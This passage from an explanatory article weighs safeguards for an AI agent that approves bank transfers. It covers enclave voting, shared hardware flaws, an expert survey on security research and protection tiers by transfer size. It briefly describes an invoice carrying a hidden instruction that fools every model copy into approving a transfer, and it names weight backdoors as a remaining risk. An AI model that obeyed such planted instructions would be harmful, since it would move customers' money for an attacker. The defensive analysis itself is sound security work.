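Instead of relying on one enclave, the bank could run the agent in three and pay if at least two approve. Suppose an attacker can compromise each enclave with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that a majority falls is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

That is more than thirty times better than a single enclave. But the calculation assumes that the enclaves have no weakness in common, which is unlikely if all three use the same processor. Suppose 0.001 of the 0.01 comes from a flaw that all three share, and the remaining 0.009 is independent. The probability becomes

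0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

The shared flaw makes up only a tenth of each enclave's risk, but it causes about four-fifths of the risk to the vote. Adding two more enclaves of the same type lowers the vote's risk only to about 0.0010, because the shared flaw still defeats all five. Removing the shared flaw lowers that risk to between 0.0002 and 0.0003 with three enclaves. Using different hardware makers therefore helps more than adding copies. Two AMD enclaves and one Intel enclave wouldn't be enough, since a single AMD flaw could still control two of the three votes.

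NVIDIA's confidential mode works with AMD and Intel processors, so the bank may struggle to find a third maker. It can instead require approval from both an AMD enclave and an Intel enclave. If their flaws are independent, the probability that both are compromised is 0.01², or 0.0001, which is lower than for a majority of three and takes one fewer server. Either enclave could then block a payment, but an officer can handle those cases. The true risk is higher than 0.0001 because both servers would still depend on NVIDIA's GPUs and drivers, and probably on the same inference software.

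Voting can also reduce random errors. If each copy has a 12% chance of approving a bad transfer and draws its tokens independently, the chance that two copies both approve it is about 1.4%. Voting doesn't help when the copies' mistakes have a shared cause. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction that fools the model, every copy reads it, and they may well all approve the transfer. Using different models helps somewhat, but an attacker can test an invoice against all of them before sending it.

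### How hard experts expect progress to be

Several of these methods depend on ordinary security work, such as protecting keys, checking software packages and restricting access. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage), and tractability meant whether an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant progress.

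| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas are highly important but hard to advance with that much time and money, and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. Only four to seven people rated each area, so small differences between the scores mean little. A tractability score of 3.43 is also slightly favourable, between "neutral" and "agree". The low score for supply-chain integrity is a greater concern for the bank, because a malicious package can defeat an enclave, a second server and a vote at once if every copy contains it.

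The survey closed in March 2025, before Sable and FlashProve appeared, and its questions were about harms far larger than a stolen payment. A bank can buy a second server or give an officer a signing key without waiting for a research breakthrough.

### Matching the protection to the transfer

The right combination depends mainly on how much the bank could lose on one decision. The amounts below are only illustrations.

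| Transfer | Protection | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Verified start-up, and a gate with a low daily limit | Losses up to the limit |
| €10,000 to €1 million | One patched enclave, the gate, and a Token-DiFR check on a second server | A deceptive invoice or a backdoor in the weights |
| Over €1 million | An AMD enclave and an Intel enclave that must both approve, the gate, and an officer | Fraud that also deceives the officer |

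If the bank can afford only one, it should choose the officer over the second enclave for the largest transfers, because the officer can stop some forged invoices as well as some tampering.

A cryptographic proof could eventually replace the second enclave. It would protect against hardware flaws that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA might share, and it would cost a few cents per decision instead of the rent for another eight GPUs. But the software is only weeks old, so for now the bank should test it alongside the enclaves. Proofs are more attractive when the person checking the decision has no reason to trust the server's owner, for example when a regulator wants to confirm which model refused a customer's payment.
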